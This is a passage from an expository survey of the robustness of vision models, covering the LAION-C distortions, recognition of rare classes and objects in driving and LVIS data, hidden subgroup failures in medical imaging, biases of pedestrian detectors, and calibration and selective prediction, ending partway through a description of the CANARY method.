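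CLIP's training data probably resembles some tests more than others. Familiarity with styles most easily explains its gains on ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch. It explains the gain on ObjectNet less easily, because workers took the pictures specially for that test, with objects in positions chosen at random. The web may still contain plenty of similar snapshots of household goods, for example in second-hand advertisements, but the 40-point gain on ObjectNet is better evidence of generalisation than the 51-point gain on ImageNet-R.

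A high score on ImageNet-C no longer shows that a model can handle unfamiliar damage to pictures, because models trained on web pictures may have seen the same kinds of damage in training. Li, Klein and colleagues (2025), in *LAION-C*, searched LAION-400M, a public collection of captioned web pictures, and easily found the kinds of noise, blur, bad weather and compression faults used in ImageNet-C. Seeing such damage in training does not guarantee success, though. A mid-sized CLIP averaged 25.5% on ImageNet-C.

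### LAION-C: six distortions meant to be new

Li and colleagues built a replacement from distortions so artificial that they should be rare even on the web. They applied each one at five strengths:

- Mosaic replaces small tiles of the picture with other photographs of a similar average colour.
- Vertical lines redraws the picture as short, slightly bent strokes.
- Glitched shifts parts of the picture sideways and moves the colour layers apart.
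- Luminance checkerboard makes neighbouring squares much lighter or darker.
- Geometric shapes covers the picture with 150 to 1,000 circles, stars and other figures.
- Stickers pastes on 100 to 1,200 small patches cut from other photographs.

LAION-C's pictures come from ImageNet's validation set, with 285 of its categories merged into 16 broad ones such as dog, boat, chair and tool. Each broad category has 273 pictures, which makes about 131,000 images in total with all the distortions. On a standard measure of the difference between image collections, LAION-C is further from the LAION pictures (about 70) than ImageNet-C is (about 40).

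Li and colleagues tested 58 vision models, GPT-4o, Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro and 19 students. They excluded a twentieth student, who reported extreme tiredness. The students first practised with other distortions, and they earned a bonus for good results. They sat in a dark booth, saw each picture for 2.5 seconds and then had 2 seconds to click on one of 16 icons. Each student judged 600 pictures, for 11,400 trials in all. The table shows accuracy averaged over the five distortion strengths. Guessing would score about 6%.

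| Distortion | ResNet-50 | GPT-4o | EVA-02 | EVA-G | Average person | Best person |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mosaic | 28.0% | 42.8% | 53.6% | 48.8% | 50.8% | 58.0% |
| Vertical lines | 18.8% | 45.4% | 58.2% | 53.6% | 43.6% | 55.3% |
| Glitched | 20.8% | 65.1% | 78.2% | 70.8% | 71.0% | 78.7% |
| Luminance checkerboard | 23.4% | 80.1% | 93.6% | 97.2% | 53.1% | 63.4% |
| Geometric shapes | 21.2% | 54.2% | 76.4% | 81.0% | 34.3% | 40.4% |
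| Stickers | 7.0% | 36.5% | 40.6% | 53.4% | 29.1% | 35.7% |
| All six | 19.9% | 54.1% | 66.8% | 67.5% | 47.0% | 55.2% |

The ResNet-50 trained only on ImageNet does far worse than people on every distortion, as such networks did in earlier comparisons. EVA-02 and the larger EVA-G beat the best person overall, but their lead comes entirely from the checkerboard, shapes and stickers distortions. On the other three, EVA-02 averages 63.3% and the best person 64.0%. People beat every model on the strongest vertical lines.

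Li and colleagues also showed how much training on a distortion can help. They took a large vision transformer trained on two billion captioned web pictures and trained it further on more than 336,000 distorted ones. Its accuracy rose from 45.2% to 80.6% on mosaics and from 19.4% to 90.0% on the strongest vertical lines. Since such training can raise accuracy by about 70 points, a model's high accuracy on a distortion that its training pictures may have contained is weak evidence of general robustness.

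### What the comparison with people supports

LAION-C is good evidence that the best models' accuracy no longer collapses whenever a picture looks strange, but weaker evidence that they recognize objects better than people do. Each student judged only two of the six distortions, so about six people saw each one. The 55.2% for the "best person" averages the best score on each distortion, so it combines scores from at least three people. With 300 pictures per person and distortion, chance alone could move a score near 50% by five or six points, more than some of the gaps in the table.

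The 2.5-second limit probably lowers people's accuracy somewhat on pictures that need deciphering. Shankar and colleagues' participants took a median of 26 seconds per picture, although they also had a thousand categories to choose from. Drivers often have less than 2.5 seconds, but unlike people looking at a still picture, they see an object move and get closer. Using 16 categories removes most of the confusions between breeds and species that lower people's scores on ImageNet. It also leaves out deciding that something belongs to none of the listed categories, which a vehicle's camera system has to do all the time.

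The distortions may also not have been entirely new to some models. EVA-type models train partly by filling in hidden patches of pictures, and Li and colleagues suggest that this may help with stickers and shapes, which also hide patches. The underlying pictures are ordinary ImageNet photographs, with the usual viewpoints and backgrounds. Good results with checkerboards may not carry over to a wet lens or low sun. Models tend to rank similarly on LAION-C and ImageNet-C (rank correlation 0.66), with about five in six pairs of models in the same order on both. The two tests therefore measure something in common, but neither can replace a test on the distortions expected in a particular camera's images.

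Shortcuts may also explain some of the sticker results. At the highest strength, stickers hide about 92% of the object, and Li and colleagues think some models get the answer from bits of background still visible between the stickers. This counts as superhuman accuracy on the test, but on a road, a system that infers "boat" from a strip of water could miss a boat on a trailer.

The models also fail on different pictures from people. Li and colleagues measured this with error consistency:

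$$\kappa=\frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e}$$

where *p*ₒ is the share of pictures that a person and a model both get right or both get wrong, and *p*ₑ is the share expected by chance. If both are right 60% of the time, they should agree on 0.6² + 0.4², or 52%, of the pictures by chance. If they actually agree on 70%, *κ* is 0.18/0.48, or about 0.38. Identical patterns of success and failure would give 1. The values for the models ranged up to about 0.45, much the same as for older models. Higher accuracy has not made the mistakes more human, so a supervisor cannot assume that a picture that is easy for a person is easy for the model.

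Dreyer, Hufe and colleagues (2025), in *From What to How*, looked for shortcuts inside several versions of CLIP. They used a second network to split CLIP's description of a picture into components that each respond to a recognisable pattern. They then estimated how much switching off each component would change the picture's match with a category name. Hundreds of influential components had little to do with the category. Some responded to text in the picture, and others arose from words with several meanings. Larger versions of CLIP had the same problem.

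Adapting CLIP to a narrow task can make shortcuts worse. Developers often keep CLIP's picture network and train a simple classifier on its output. When Dreyer and colleagues did this for photographs of skin lesions, the classifier relied on features of the background, and correcting for them made it more robust. Comparing pictures with category names requires no new training, so it depended less on the quirks of a particular collection. A developer who starts from a robust model can therefore lose some of that robustness by training it on a few thousand pictures from one clinic.

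### Objects in unusual orientations

CLIP's 72.3% accuracy on ObjectNet is the best sign here that web-scale training helps models recognize objects in unusual positions. That is still well below the roughly 95% that people scored in a small test by Barbu and colleagues, although newer models may have narrowed the gap.

Naming an object is a different task from judging how it is turned. A classifier should answer "chair" from every side, so its training rewards ignoring rotation. A robot arm must do both to pick up a mug by its handle. *Rotated, but How Far?* (Wang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) tested how well 12 multimodal language models judge rotation, mostly by asking them to compare views of the same object. The test used photographs of 73 products on a turntable, taken every five degrees.

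The models could usually tell whether an object had turned, with an average accuracy of 87.8%. But when asked whether the rotation was below, equal to or above 90 degrees, they averaged 37.9%, barely better than the 33.3% expected from guessing, while people scored 93.3%. At sorting rotations into small, medium and large, the models averaged 40.5% and people 88.9%. OpenAI's GPT-5.4, the best model overall, scored 97.9% at detecting a rotation, 40.3% on the 90-degree question and 53.1% at judging the rough size.

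Wang and colleagues examined three open models closely. When asked for the exact angle, these models chose 0, 90 or 180 degrees at least 91.8% of the time, although six of the nine possible answers were other angles. They answered much the same way without the pictures, so their answers apparently came largely from which angles are common in text. People got only 56.5% of the exact angles right, but they tended to confuse neighbouring ones such as 30 and 45 degrees.

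These scores do not show that the models would fail to name a rotated object, because the test did not involve naming. The products were also rotated only about their vertical axis, as if someone had walked around them, so none lay on its side or upside down like the bus in Alcorn and colleagues' pictures.

The models contained some of the missing information. Wang and colleagues trained a simple linear classifier on the internal numbers behind a model's answers, and it estimated the rough size of a rotation much more accurately than the model's own answers did. They then built a small add-on that reads this information from the image network and passes it to the language model as text. The add-on raised the average score over all eight tasks by 7.9 to 12.6 points in three models. The best open model had started at 46.8%, so even the largest gain would leave it below 60%, compared with an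 average of 81.8% for people.

Training on more varied pictures also helps networks judge an object's orientation. Sommer and colleagues collected 22.8 million frames from videos of everyday objects filmed from many sides, often from almost all the way around. A network trained on these frames estimated rotation more accurately than earlier general-purpose models on every test but one, a set of photographs taken mostly from the usual angles. When also trained on that set's own training pictures, the network outperformed the earlier models there too.

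## What do averages hide about rare objects?

If an object appears in one street image in 10,000 and a detector misses it half the time, the misses occur in one image in 20,000 and add 0.005 percentage points to the error rate. A detector that never found the object would add 0.01 points, and the difference would be too small to notice when comparing the two detectors' error rates.

A random set of 50,000 test images would contain about five examples of the object. A detector that misses half of these objects has a 1 in 32 chance of finding all five. If it finds three, its true recall could be anywhere from about 15% to 95%. Measuring a recall near 50% to within five points takes about 385 examples, or almost four million random images.

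Mean average precision gives every class the same weight, so a class with ten test objects counts as much as one with 10,000. This keeps common objects from outweighing rare ones only if the rare ones have their own class, and in driving tests they often don't. *Towards Long-Tailed 3D Detection* (Peri, Dave and colleagues, 2022) examines nuScenes, a collection of street recordings from cameras and lidar (a laser scanner that measures distances). The standard nuScenes test leaves out strollers and debris, and combines adults, children, police officers and construction workers into one class, "pedestrian". Most pedestrians are adults, so the pedestrian score is a poor measure of how well a system detects children.

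ImageNet's largest training category has 1.8 times as many images as its smallest. In the driving dataset nuScenes, the most common class has 1,670 times as many labelled objects as the rarest, and in Argoverse 2, another driving dataset, the ratio is 2,500.

### Why training neglects rare classes

Having few training examples is a problem in itself. In *LVIS*, Gupta, Dollár and Girshick (2019) trained a detector on 1,000 of COCO's 118,000 training images. Its average precision was 9.8%, down from 36.4% with the full set, although 89% of the categories still had more than 20 labelled objects.

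Training also favours common classes because it minimises an average. If class *c* has *n*꜀ of the *N* training examples and a mean loss of *ℓ*꜀ (the loss measures how wrong the scores are), the quantity to be lowered is

$$L=\frac{1}{N}\sum_c n_c\,\ell_c$$

When the most common class has 1,670 times as many training examples as the rarest, lowering its mean loss by 0.001 reduces the overall loss as much as lowering the rarest class's mean loss by 1.67. Training therefore does little to make the network learn features that are useful only for recognizing the rare class.

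Rare objects that resemble common ones are also at a disadvantage because choosing the common class often produces fewer errors. Suppose a street has 33 adults for every child, and any given child is ten times as likely as any given adult to produce a certain blurry image. The figure in that image is still about three times as likely to be an adult, so answering "adult" produces the fewest errors. *Long-Tailed 3D Detection via Multi-Modal Late-Fusion* (Ma, Peri and colleagues, 2023) found this pattern in nuScenes, where detectors most often confused rare classes with the dominant class of the same group, for example emergency vehicles with cars and police officers with ordinary adults.

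### Showing the network rare objects more often

Gupta and colleagues built LVIS to measure these problems. Annotators named the objects they could find in COCO's photographs, using a much longer list than COCO's 80 categories. The first 5,000 images contained 977 categories, half of them with nine objects or fewer. Labelling more images adds examples of known categories but also turns up new rare ones. *MosaicFusion* (2023) describes a later version with 1,203 categories: 337 rare ones with 1 to 10 training images each, 461 common ones with 11 to 100, and 405 frequent ones with more than 100.

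Checking every image for every category would have been far too much work, so for each category the annotators prepared one set of images in which they marked every example and another that contained none. The test scores a detector on that category using only those two sets.

An ordinary detector from 2019 had an average precision of 27.7% on frequent categories and 3.2% on rare ones. The score on rare categories fell below 1% when researchers discarded detections with a confidence below 5%, as was standard. The detector had found some of the rare objects, but with such low confidence that a robot using a normal cut-off would have ignored them.

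The simplest remedy is to show the network images of rare objects more often. If *f*꜀ is the share of training images that contain category *c*, Gupta and colleagues repeat those images by a factor of

$$r_c=\max\!\left(1,\sqrt{t/f_c}\right)$$

where *t* is a threshold below which repetition starts. The training set had 57,000 images. With *t* = 0.001, a category found in five of them gets a factor of about 3.4, and with *t* = 0.01 about 11. The table gives average precision for object outlines instead of boxes.

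| Training method | Rare | Common | Frequent |
|---|---|---|---|
| No repetition | 3.2% | 21.3% | 27.7% |
| Repetition, *t* = 0.001 | 13.4% | 23.2% | 27.1% |
| Repetition, *t* = 0.01 | 9.8% | 22.7% | 25.6% |
| Every category equally often | 8.5% | 19.0% | 22.3% |

Moderate repetition quadrupled the score on rare categories while barely lowering it on frequent ones. Stronger repetition scored lower on all three groups, probably because the network memorised the few repeated pictures. Re-weighting, which multiplies the loss on rare examples instead of repeating them, has a similar effect on average. Weighting each class by the inverse of its frequency corresponds roughly to the last row.

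Repeating rare objects in the training data can also make a detector report ones that are not there, because it overstates how common they are. Peri and colleagues stopped rebalancing and otherwise altering the data for the last quarter of training. In one lidar detector, this raised average precision on rare classes from 4.3% to 7.4% but lowered it on common ones from 77.1% to 73.8%. In another, both scores fell.

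New examples would be better than repeated ones. One method for driving data cuts rare objects out of some scenes and pastes them into others. According to Ma and colleagues, this helped with moderately uncommon classes such as bicycles, but not much with debris or strollers. *MosaicFusion* uses an image generator to produce extra training pictures. Generated pictures may be easier to recognize than real ones, as Dünkel and colleagues found with snow. Developers therefore need real photographs to measure the benefit.

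### Web-trained detectors and the gap on LVIS

Training on captioned web pictures has improved detection of rare categories more than rebalancing a small collection has. The newer detectors accept category names as text, much as CLIP does, so they can look for objects that have no labelled examples in LVIS. Liu, Lin and Wang (2026), in *VL-SAM-v3*, compared several of these detectors without training them on LVIS's labels. These are their average precisions on the LVIS validation set.

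| Detector | Rare | Common | Frequent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grounding DINO, small version | 10.1% | 15.3% | 29.9% |
| LLMDet, large version | 31.6% | 38.8% | 50.2% |
| SAM 3 | 54.9% | 51.1% | 55.1% |
| SAM 3 with added visual memory | 55.8% | 51.7% | 55.1% |

The gap between rare and frequent categories has almost disappeared for SAM 3. *VL-DINO* (2026) reports a similar result for another detector, which scored 41.8% on rare categories and 40.2% overall. These scores are not strictly comparable with those from 2019, which came from an earlier version of LVIS and measured outlines, but a change in scoring is very unlikely to explain such a large improvement.

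Liu and colleagues added the visual memory shown in the last row. Before searching for a category, the program looks up the 12 most relevant labelled examples in a large store, averages their descriptions and marks the parts of the new image that resemble the average. This raised a small LLMDet model's score on rare categories from 26.0% to 35.2% without changing its score on frequent ones. SAM 3 gained less than a point, perhaps because its training had already covered most of these objects.

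"Rare" in LVIS means rare in LVIS's training photographs. An object found in five of them may appear in thousands of pictures on the web, so a web-trained detector may have seen it often. The result shows that collecting more pictures can solve the problem for objects that people photograph and name. It is weaker evidence about objects that seldom appear in any collection, or that look different when seen from a moving car. The group averages are more reliable than the scores for single categories, which Gupta and colleagues call unstable when test examples are few.

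### Rare classes in driving data

When Peri and colleagues retrained CenterPoint, a leading lidar detector, on 18 nuScenes classes, its average precision was 76.4% on the common classes and 3.5% on the rare ones. It was only 0.1% each for children and strollers. A child with a well-placed box labelled "adult" also counts as an error, and the researchers found such mistakes were frequent, so the low score does not mean that CenterPoint missed almost every child.

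Ma and colleagues have since added detectors from 2025 and 2026 to their comparison. Common classes have more than 50,000 labelled objects each, and rare ones fewer than 5,000. They count a detection as correct if its centre is within a set distance of the object's true centre, and they average the score over distance limits from half a metre to four metres.

| Detector | Sensors | Common | Medium | Rare |
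|---|---|---|---|---|
| DenseBEV (2026) | Cameras | 54.9% | 33.1% | 4.7% |
| CenterPoint (2021) | Lidar | 76.4% | 43.1% | 3.5% |
| CCF (2026) | Both | 79.8% | 56.2% | 9.2% |
| FOMO-3D (2025) | Both | 79.9% | 59.6% | 27.6% |
| Ma and colleagues' best | Both | 80.7% | 64.0% | 29.2% |

The last three detectors score almost equally on common classes, but on rare classes the best scores three times as high as CCF. The camera-only detector does badly on rare classes, though some of its errors come from inaccurate distance estimates, which also lower its score on common classes.

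The best method runs a lidar detector and an ordinary image detector separately. It projects each lidar box onto the image and looks for an image box that overlaps it. If the two detectors disagree about the class, the program keeps the lidar detector's position and the image detector's label. A stroller has few lidar points on it and is hard even for people to recognise from them, but it is much easier to recognise in a photograph. If the detectors agree on class *c*, the program combines their confidence:

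$$p(c\mid\text{image},\text{lidar})\propto\frac{p(c\mid\text{image})\;p(c\mid\text{lidar})}{p(c)}$$

Each detector's confidence already reflects how rare the class is, so the program divides by *p*(*c*), the frequency of the class, to avoid counting that rarity twice. The detectors don't need matching training data, so the image detector can also learn from large collections of ordinary photographs.

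Replacing the image detector's output with the correct, human-drawn boxes raised the score on rare classes from 29.2% to 73.6%, so most of the remaining weakness lies in finding and naming the objects in images. The 29.2% may be slightly too high. Ma and colleagues tuned the method's settings on a validation set and report results on nuScenes's official validation images. If these are the same images, the tuning inflated the scores.

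Rare cases also occur within common classes, where even separate scores for each class don't reveal them. *Improving the Intra-class Long-tail in 3D Detection via Rare Example Mining* (2022) gives the example of vehicles with irregular shapes. Its method estimates how unusual the model's internal description of each object is, then sends the most unusual objects to people for labelling. The method improved performance on rare objects by about 31%.

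### Waymo's collection of rare scenarios

*WOD-E2E* (Xu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes a collection of rare driving situations published by Waymo, which operates driverless taxis. It contains 4,021 driving segments from eight cameras, sorted into 11 categories such as construction zones, cyclists, special vehicles and debris. The researchers found these segments by searching driving logs with hand-written rules and a multimodal language model. In a trial on 6.4 million miles of driving, the search picked out 6,888 miles, and human reviewers kept about 30% of those, or about 0.03% of the total.

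The rules relied partly on labels that Waymo's software had already produced, such as detected objects and their movements. The search could therefore miss situations in which the software failed to detect an object, so the collection probably underrepresents the cases that matter most for recognition.

The test scores driving rather than object recognition. A program receives the camera images, the car's recent movement and a direction such as "go left", and proposes a path for the next five seconds. For each scene, trained people have rated three possible paths from 0 to 10, deducting two points for a safety, legal or reaction-time fault and one for needless braking or inefficiency. The proposed path gets the rating *s* of a reference path if it stays close to it, and otherwise

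$$s\times 0.1^{\,r-1}$$

where *r* is the distance from the reference path divided by the permitted distance. At speeds above about 40 km/h, the permitted sideways distance after five seconds is 1.8 metres. A path 2.25 metres away from a reference rated 10 has *r* = 1.25 and gets 5.6. The final score uses the best match among the three references, averages the results at three and five seconds, and cannot fall below 4.

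Poutine, the best 2025 entry that Xu and colleagues describe, averaged 7.99. Because the minimum score is 4, a program could average 8.0 by choosing a perfect path in two-thirds of the scenes and a completely wrong one in the rest, or by choosing a path rated 8 in every scene. The average therefore does not show how often a program fails badly, even in a test made entirely of rare situations.

### Objects that are on no list

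A detector with a fixed list of classes cannot correctly name a mattress on the road if "mattress" is not on the list. During training, everything without a labelled box counts as background, so if mattresses appear unlabelled in the training images, the network learns to ignore them. In use, it may draw no box around a mattress, or label it as a listed object that looks similar. A wrong label may do little harm if the car brakes anyway, but without a box the car may not react at all. Detectors may fail on an overturned lorry for a different reason. "Lorry" is usually on the list, but the training images show lorries upright. Alcorn and colleagues found that networks failed in the same way on a rotated school bus.

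Some newer systems don't need a fixed list of categories. A multimodal language model first generates names for what is in the image, and a detector then searches for those names. Liu and colleagues tested this with SAM 3 on a smaller set of LVIS images. Its average precision was 59.1% when it was given the category names and 49.9% when a language model generated them. For rare categories, the figures were 61.9% and 52.6%. The detector can't search for an object that the language model doesn't name. Some hazards are also hard to enclose in a bounding box; Xu and colleagues give the example of a flock of birds.

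A car can also avoid an obstacle without knowing its name. *SegmentMeIfYouCan* (2021) tests this with two tasks. In the first, a program must mark every pixel of any unknown kind of object, anywhere in 100 street scenes. In the second, it must mark every object on the road ahead, known or unknown, in 327 images. Both tasks were difficult for the methods available in 2021.

These collections are too small to establish safety. A program that handled all 100 scenes correctly could still fail on 3% of similar scenes. The conditions were also favourable. *Perception Datasets for Anomaly Detection in Autonomous Driving* (2023) notes that the obstacle images were taken in Germany and Switzerland, in daylight and clear weather.

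### Subgroups without labels

Sometimes the objects a system misses share a label with those it finds, so the test doesn't show that they form a separate group. *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues, 2019) reports a case of this in a network that detects collapsed lungs in chest X-rays. A radiologist who reviewed the network's errors found that many of the missed cases had no chest drain, the tube that doctors insert to treat the condition.

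The usual score for such a network is AUC, the chance that the network ranks a random image with the condition above a random image without it. Guessing gives 0.5. The network scored 0.87 overall, 0.94 on cases with a drain and 0.77 on cases without one. Its precision was 90% with a drain and 60% without. About 80% of the collapsed lungs in the test images had a drain, so the overall score mostly reflected them. Those patients were already receiving treatment. The network did worse on patients without a drain, who most needed to be found because an untreated collapsed lung can be fatal.

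The drain is a shortcut, like the grass behind a cow, but a network can also do badly on a subgroup because the subgroup is small or its signs are faint. In another network, recall for hip fractures was 98.1% overall but 90.0% for the 38 subtle ones. Developers can look for such subgroups by labelling likely ones in advance, as was done with the fractures, or by examining errors, as was done with the drains. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues also used a program to group images by the network's internal representation of them. In the chest X-rays, only 17% of cases in the high-error group had a drain, compared with 84% in the low-error group. The program found no useful grouping in limb X-rays.

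Categories that hospitals already record can point to the wrong cause of an error. *Slicing Through Bias* (2024) examined a known gap between men and women in the detection of collapsed lungs. The gap was no longer significant once the researchers balanced the data for chest drains, so much of it came from the drains. *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) points out that recorded categories also miss differences in how a machine took the image. Grouping images by the network's internal description of them may miss these differences too, because networks learn to ignore them during training.

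Newer models still have this problem. *Aggregate Accuracy Hides Diagnosis-Specific Failure in Medical Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports that multimodal models perform very poorly on particular chest findings while their overall accuracy looks acceptable. In medicine, separate results for relevant subgroups are already an important requirement for approval by the US Food and Drug Administration, according to *Recommendations on compiling test datasets for evaluating artificial intelligence solutions in pathology*.

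### Which pedestrians do detectors miss?

In *Dark-Skin Individuals Are at More Risk on the Street*, Li, Sarro and colleagues (2023) tested eight pedestrian detectors on street images from four collections. They labelled 19,524 adults and 591 children, counting only people who were at least 50 pixels tall and mostly unobstructed. In the latest version of the study, the detectors missed 43.9% of the children and 23.8% of the adults on average. They missed children significantly more often than adults in 30 of the 32 combinations of detector and collection.

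More accurate detectors did not have more equal miss rates for adults and children. Faster R-CNN missed 5.2% of adults and 26.1% of children. Its overall miss rate works out at 5.9%, and would have risen only to 8.0% if it had missed every child.

Li and colleagues suggest that children are harder to detect because they are smaller. The missed pedestrians tended to have small bounding boxes, but distant adults would too. Comparing children with adults of the same height in pixels would show whether size explains the whole gap. At night, the average miss rate rose to 63.2% for children and 37.7% for adults, although the figure for children is based on only about 70 children. Women's miss rate was nearly the same as men's by day but about three percentage points higher at night.

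The result on skin tone changed between versions of the study. The first version reported that detectors missed dark-skinned people more often than light-skinned people, by 7.5 percentage points. The latest, now titled *Bias Behind the Wheel*, gives average miss rates of 29.7% for dark-skinned and 30.2% for light-skinned people, a difference that is not statistically significant. The difference was significant for three of the eight detectors, which missed light-skinned people more often, by 2.2 to 3.9 points. Both versions use the same number of labelled people, so the change presumably comes from how the researchers ran or scored the detectors.

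The study's own results therefore no longer support the claim in the original title. The new figures do not rule out a difference between skin tones, because only one of the four collections had skin-tone labels, covering 789 dark-skinned and 2,724 light-skinned people. At miss rates near 30%, samples of that size leave an uncertainty of almost four points either way. The gap between children and adults is about 20 points, far too large for chance to explain.

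## Can a recognition system tell when it is wrong?

No developer can collect examples of every rare object, viewpoint and kind of weather, so any recognition system will make some errors. These errors do less harm if the system signals that an answer is doubtful, because a robot can then slow down, take another look or hand over to a person. Tesla's cars, for example, have a warning for degraded cameras. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) describes a self-driving car that relies more on its other sensors when its network cannot confidently identify what is ahead.

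### How a network produces a confidence score

A classifier's last layer gives a raw score *z* for each class. A calculation called softmax turns these scores into percentages:

$$p_k=\frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

The largest percentage is the network's confidence in its answer. For the seven published scores in the Samoyed example, it is 99.996%. The percentages add up to 100, as probabilities should, but the formula doesn't account for how often the network is right. It also divides the full 100% among the listed classes even when the picture shows none of them.

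Training tends to make a network overconfident. It reduces a loss, which for each training picture is the negative logarithm of the network's confidence in the correct class. Once the network classifies nearly all its training pictures correctly, further training can lower the loss mainly by raising that confidence. On new pictures the network is less accurate but almost as confident. Guo and colleagues observed this in a 110-layer residual network trained on CIFAR-100, a collection of small pictures in 100 categories. Late in training, the loss on test pictures got worse while the test error fell from 29% to 27%. A developer who picks the version with the lowest error therefore picks an overconfident one.

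### Expected calibration error

A classifier is calibrated if 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are right, and likewise at every other level of confidence. To measure how far it is from this, researchers sort its answers into bins by confidence and compare the average confidence in each bin with the accuracy. The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap, weighted by the number of answers in each bin:

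$$\text{ECE}=\sum_{m=1}^{M}\frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\big|\text{acc}(B_m)-\text{conf}(B_m)\big|$$

Here *n* is the total number of answers and |*B*ₘ| is the number in bin *m*. Suppose a classifier gives 1,000 answers that fall into three bins.

| Confidence | Answers | Average confidence | Accuracy | Gap | Contribution to ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Above 90% | 600 | 95% | 90% | 5 points | 0.6 × 5 = 3.0 |
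| 60% to 90% | 300 | 75% | 65% | 10 points | 0.3 × 10 = 3.0 |
| Below 60% | 100 | 45% | 50% | 5 points | 0.1 × 5 = 0.5 |

The expected calibration error (ECE) is 6.5%. The top bin, which holds the most confident answers, matters most for safety because a system is likely to act on those answers without a check. It contains 60 errors, while its average confidence of 95% implies only 30.

ECE can be misleading. Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019), in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, point out that a program can be perfectly calibrated and still uninformative. The classifier in the example has an overall accuracy of 78.5%. If it gave every answer with 78.5% confidence, its ECE would be zero, but its confidence would not help anyone find the errors. ECE also depends on the number of bins used to calculate it. Minderer, Djolonga and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting the Calibration of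 Modern Neural Networks*, found that for one group of networks, ECE rose as the error rate rose under one choice of bins, but fell as the error rate rose under another.

### Temperature scaling and later networks

On CIFAR-100, Guo and colleagues measured an expected calibration error (ECE) of 4.9% for LeNet, a small network designed in the 1990s, and 16.5% for a 110-layer residual network. Greater depth and width worsened calibration, even where they improved accuracy.

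The remedy they recommend, temperature scaling, divides the raw scores by the same number *T* before the softmax calculation. If the scores for three classes are 4, 2 and 1, the confidence in the first is 84%. With *T* = 2, the scores become 2, 1 and 0.5, and the confidence drops to 63%. The order of the classes stays the same, so the answers and the accuracy do not change. Developers choose the *T* that gives the lowest loss on validation pictures. Temperature scaling cut the ECE of a 152-layer ResNet on ImageNet from 5.5% to 1.9%. It also worked better on image tests than methods with many more adjustable numbers.

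Guo and colleagues saw a trend towards more accurate but worse-calibrated networks. Minderer and colleagues compared 180 models from 16 families and found that this trend had not continued. Vision transformers were both more accurate and better calibrated than older networks, even after temperature scaling. Minderer and colleagues suspect that a network's design matters more than the number of training pictures, though they did not isolate what in the design is responsible. One residual network had an expected calibration error (ECE) of about 1.8% after pretraining on either 1.3 million or 300 million pictures.

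Adjusting a model after training can undo good calibration. Test-time prompt tuning changes the text that CLIP compares with a picture, to make CLIP's answers to several altered copies of that picture more decisive. This can raise accuracy, but it also raises confidence whether or not the answer is right. *Prompting without Panic* (Hebbalaguppe, Kandar and colleagues, 2025) reports an average ECE of 11.7% after such tuning. The paper's own version starts from descriptions of each category's appearance and keeps the texts for different categories well apart, which reduced the average ECE to 4.1%.

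### What happens when the pictures change

Temperature scaling fits *T* to one set of pictures, and Guo and colleagues assume that later pictures come from the same distribution. To test the method when this assumption fails, Ovadia and colleagues calibrated a 50-layer ResNet on ordinary ImageNet pictures and measured its ECE on 80 damaged versions of the test set (16 kinds of damage at five strengths, from ImageNet-C). The table gives the median and quartiles of the ECE over these versions.

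| Method | Network runs per picture | Lowest quarter below | Median | Highest quarter above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain softmax confidence | 1 | 5.7% | 10.2% | 16.4% |
| Temperature scaling | 1 | 3.1% | 7.2% | 12.9% |
| Dropout during use | 128 | 1.7% | 4.3% | 10.9% |
| Ensemble | 10 | 2.2% | 3.2% | 5.3% |

Temperature scaling still helped on damaged pictures, but much less than on undamaged ones. The two better methods average several answers. An ensemble runs ten networks trained from different random starting weights, while dropout during use runs one network repeatedly with different units switched off. The answers mostly agree on a clear picture but tend to differ on a damaged one, which lowers the average confidence. On a smaller collection of pictures, an ensemble of five networks gave most of the benefit.

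Minderer and colleagues found that calibration also worsens on damaged pictures in newer models, but more slowly in vision transformers than in other families, and in large models than in small ones. They consider the loss of accuracy the bigger practical problem for these models. Good calibration doesn't make up for that loss. If a calibrated classifier is right half the time in heavy fog, it reports about 50% confidence, but a robot using it still can't reliably identify what is in front of it.

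### Declining doubtful cases

In selective prediction, the system acts only on answers whose confidence exceeds a cut-off. Coverage is the share of answers it acts on. A higher cut-off usually lowers the error rate among those answers but also reduces coverage, as the classifier from the ECE example shows.

| Cut-off | Coverage | Errors accepted | Error rate among accepted answers | Right answers declined |
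|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 215 | 21.5% | 0 |
| 60% | 90% | 165 | 18.3% | 50 |
| 90% | 60% | 60 | 10.0% | 245 |

At the highest cut-off, the system avoids 155 errors by declining 400 answers, most of which were right.

The best cut-off depends on costs. If an error costs *C* times as much as declining, an answer with probability *p* of being right is worth accepting only if (1 − *p*)*C* < 1, or

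$$p>1-\frac{1}{C}$$

If a wrong answer does 100 times as much harm as declining to answer, the system should answer only when it is at least 99% confident. This cut-off depends on calibration, meaning that the system's confidence matches how often it is right. If answers given with 99% confidence are right only 95% of the time, answering does five times as much harm on average as declining.

Selective prediction also requires that right answers have higher confidence than wrong ones, which calibration does not ensure. Minderer and colleagues compared a more accurate network with a better-calibrated one under various penalties. The more accurate network had the lower total penalty as long as the system declined no more than 70% of pictures, so they advise choosing accuracy over calibration in such cases. They assumed a fixed penalty for declining, as when a doctor reviews each scan the system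 declines. For a car the penalty varies, since braking hard is a nuisance on an empty street but can cause a crash on a motorway.

### CANARY and confident errors

No practical confidence cut-off catches errors made with high confidence. In *A Canary in the Neural Mine*, Shin and Kim (2026) try to catch more of these errors by using information that the softmax confidence leaves out. Just before its last layer, a mid-sized vision transformer represents a picture as 768 numbers, called features, which the softmax confidence reduces to one number. Two pictures can therefore have the same confidence even if one has very unusual features for its predicted class.

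Their method, CANARY, needs no retraining:

1. It collects the features of all training pictures that the network classified correctly and removes the 512 directions in which they vary most. Those directions mainly separate the classes, which the confidence already reflects.
2. For a new picture, it measures the distance between what remains of the features and the 100th-nearest training picture of the predicted class.
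3. It converts this distance into *s*ᵣ, the share of correctly classified validation pictures that lie farther away, and converts the softmax confidence into a similar share, *s*ₘ.
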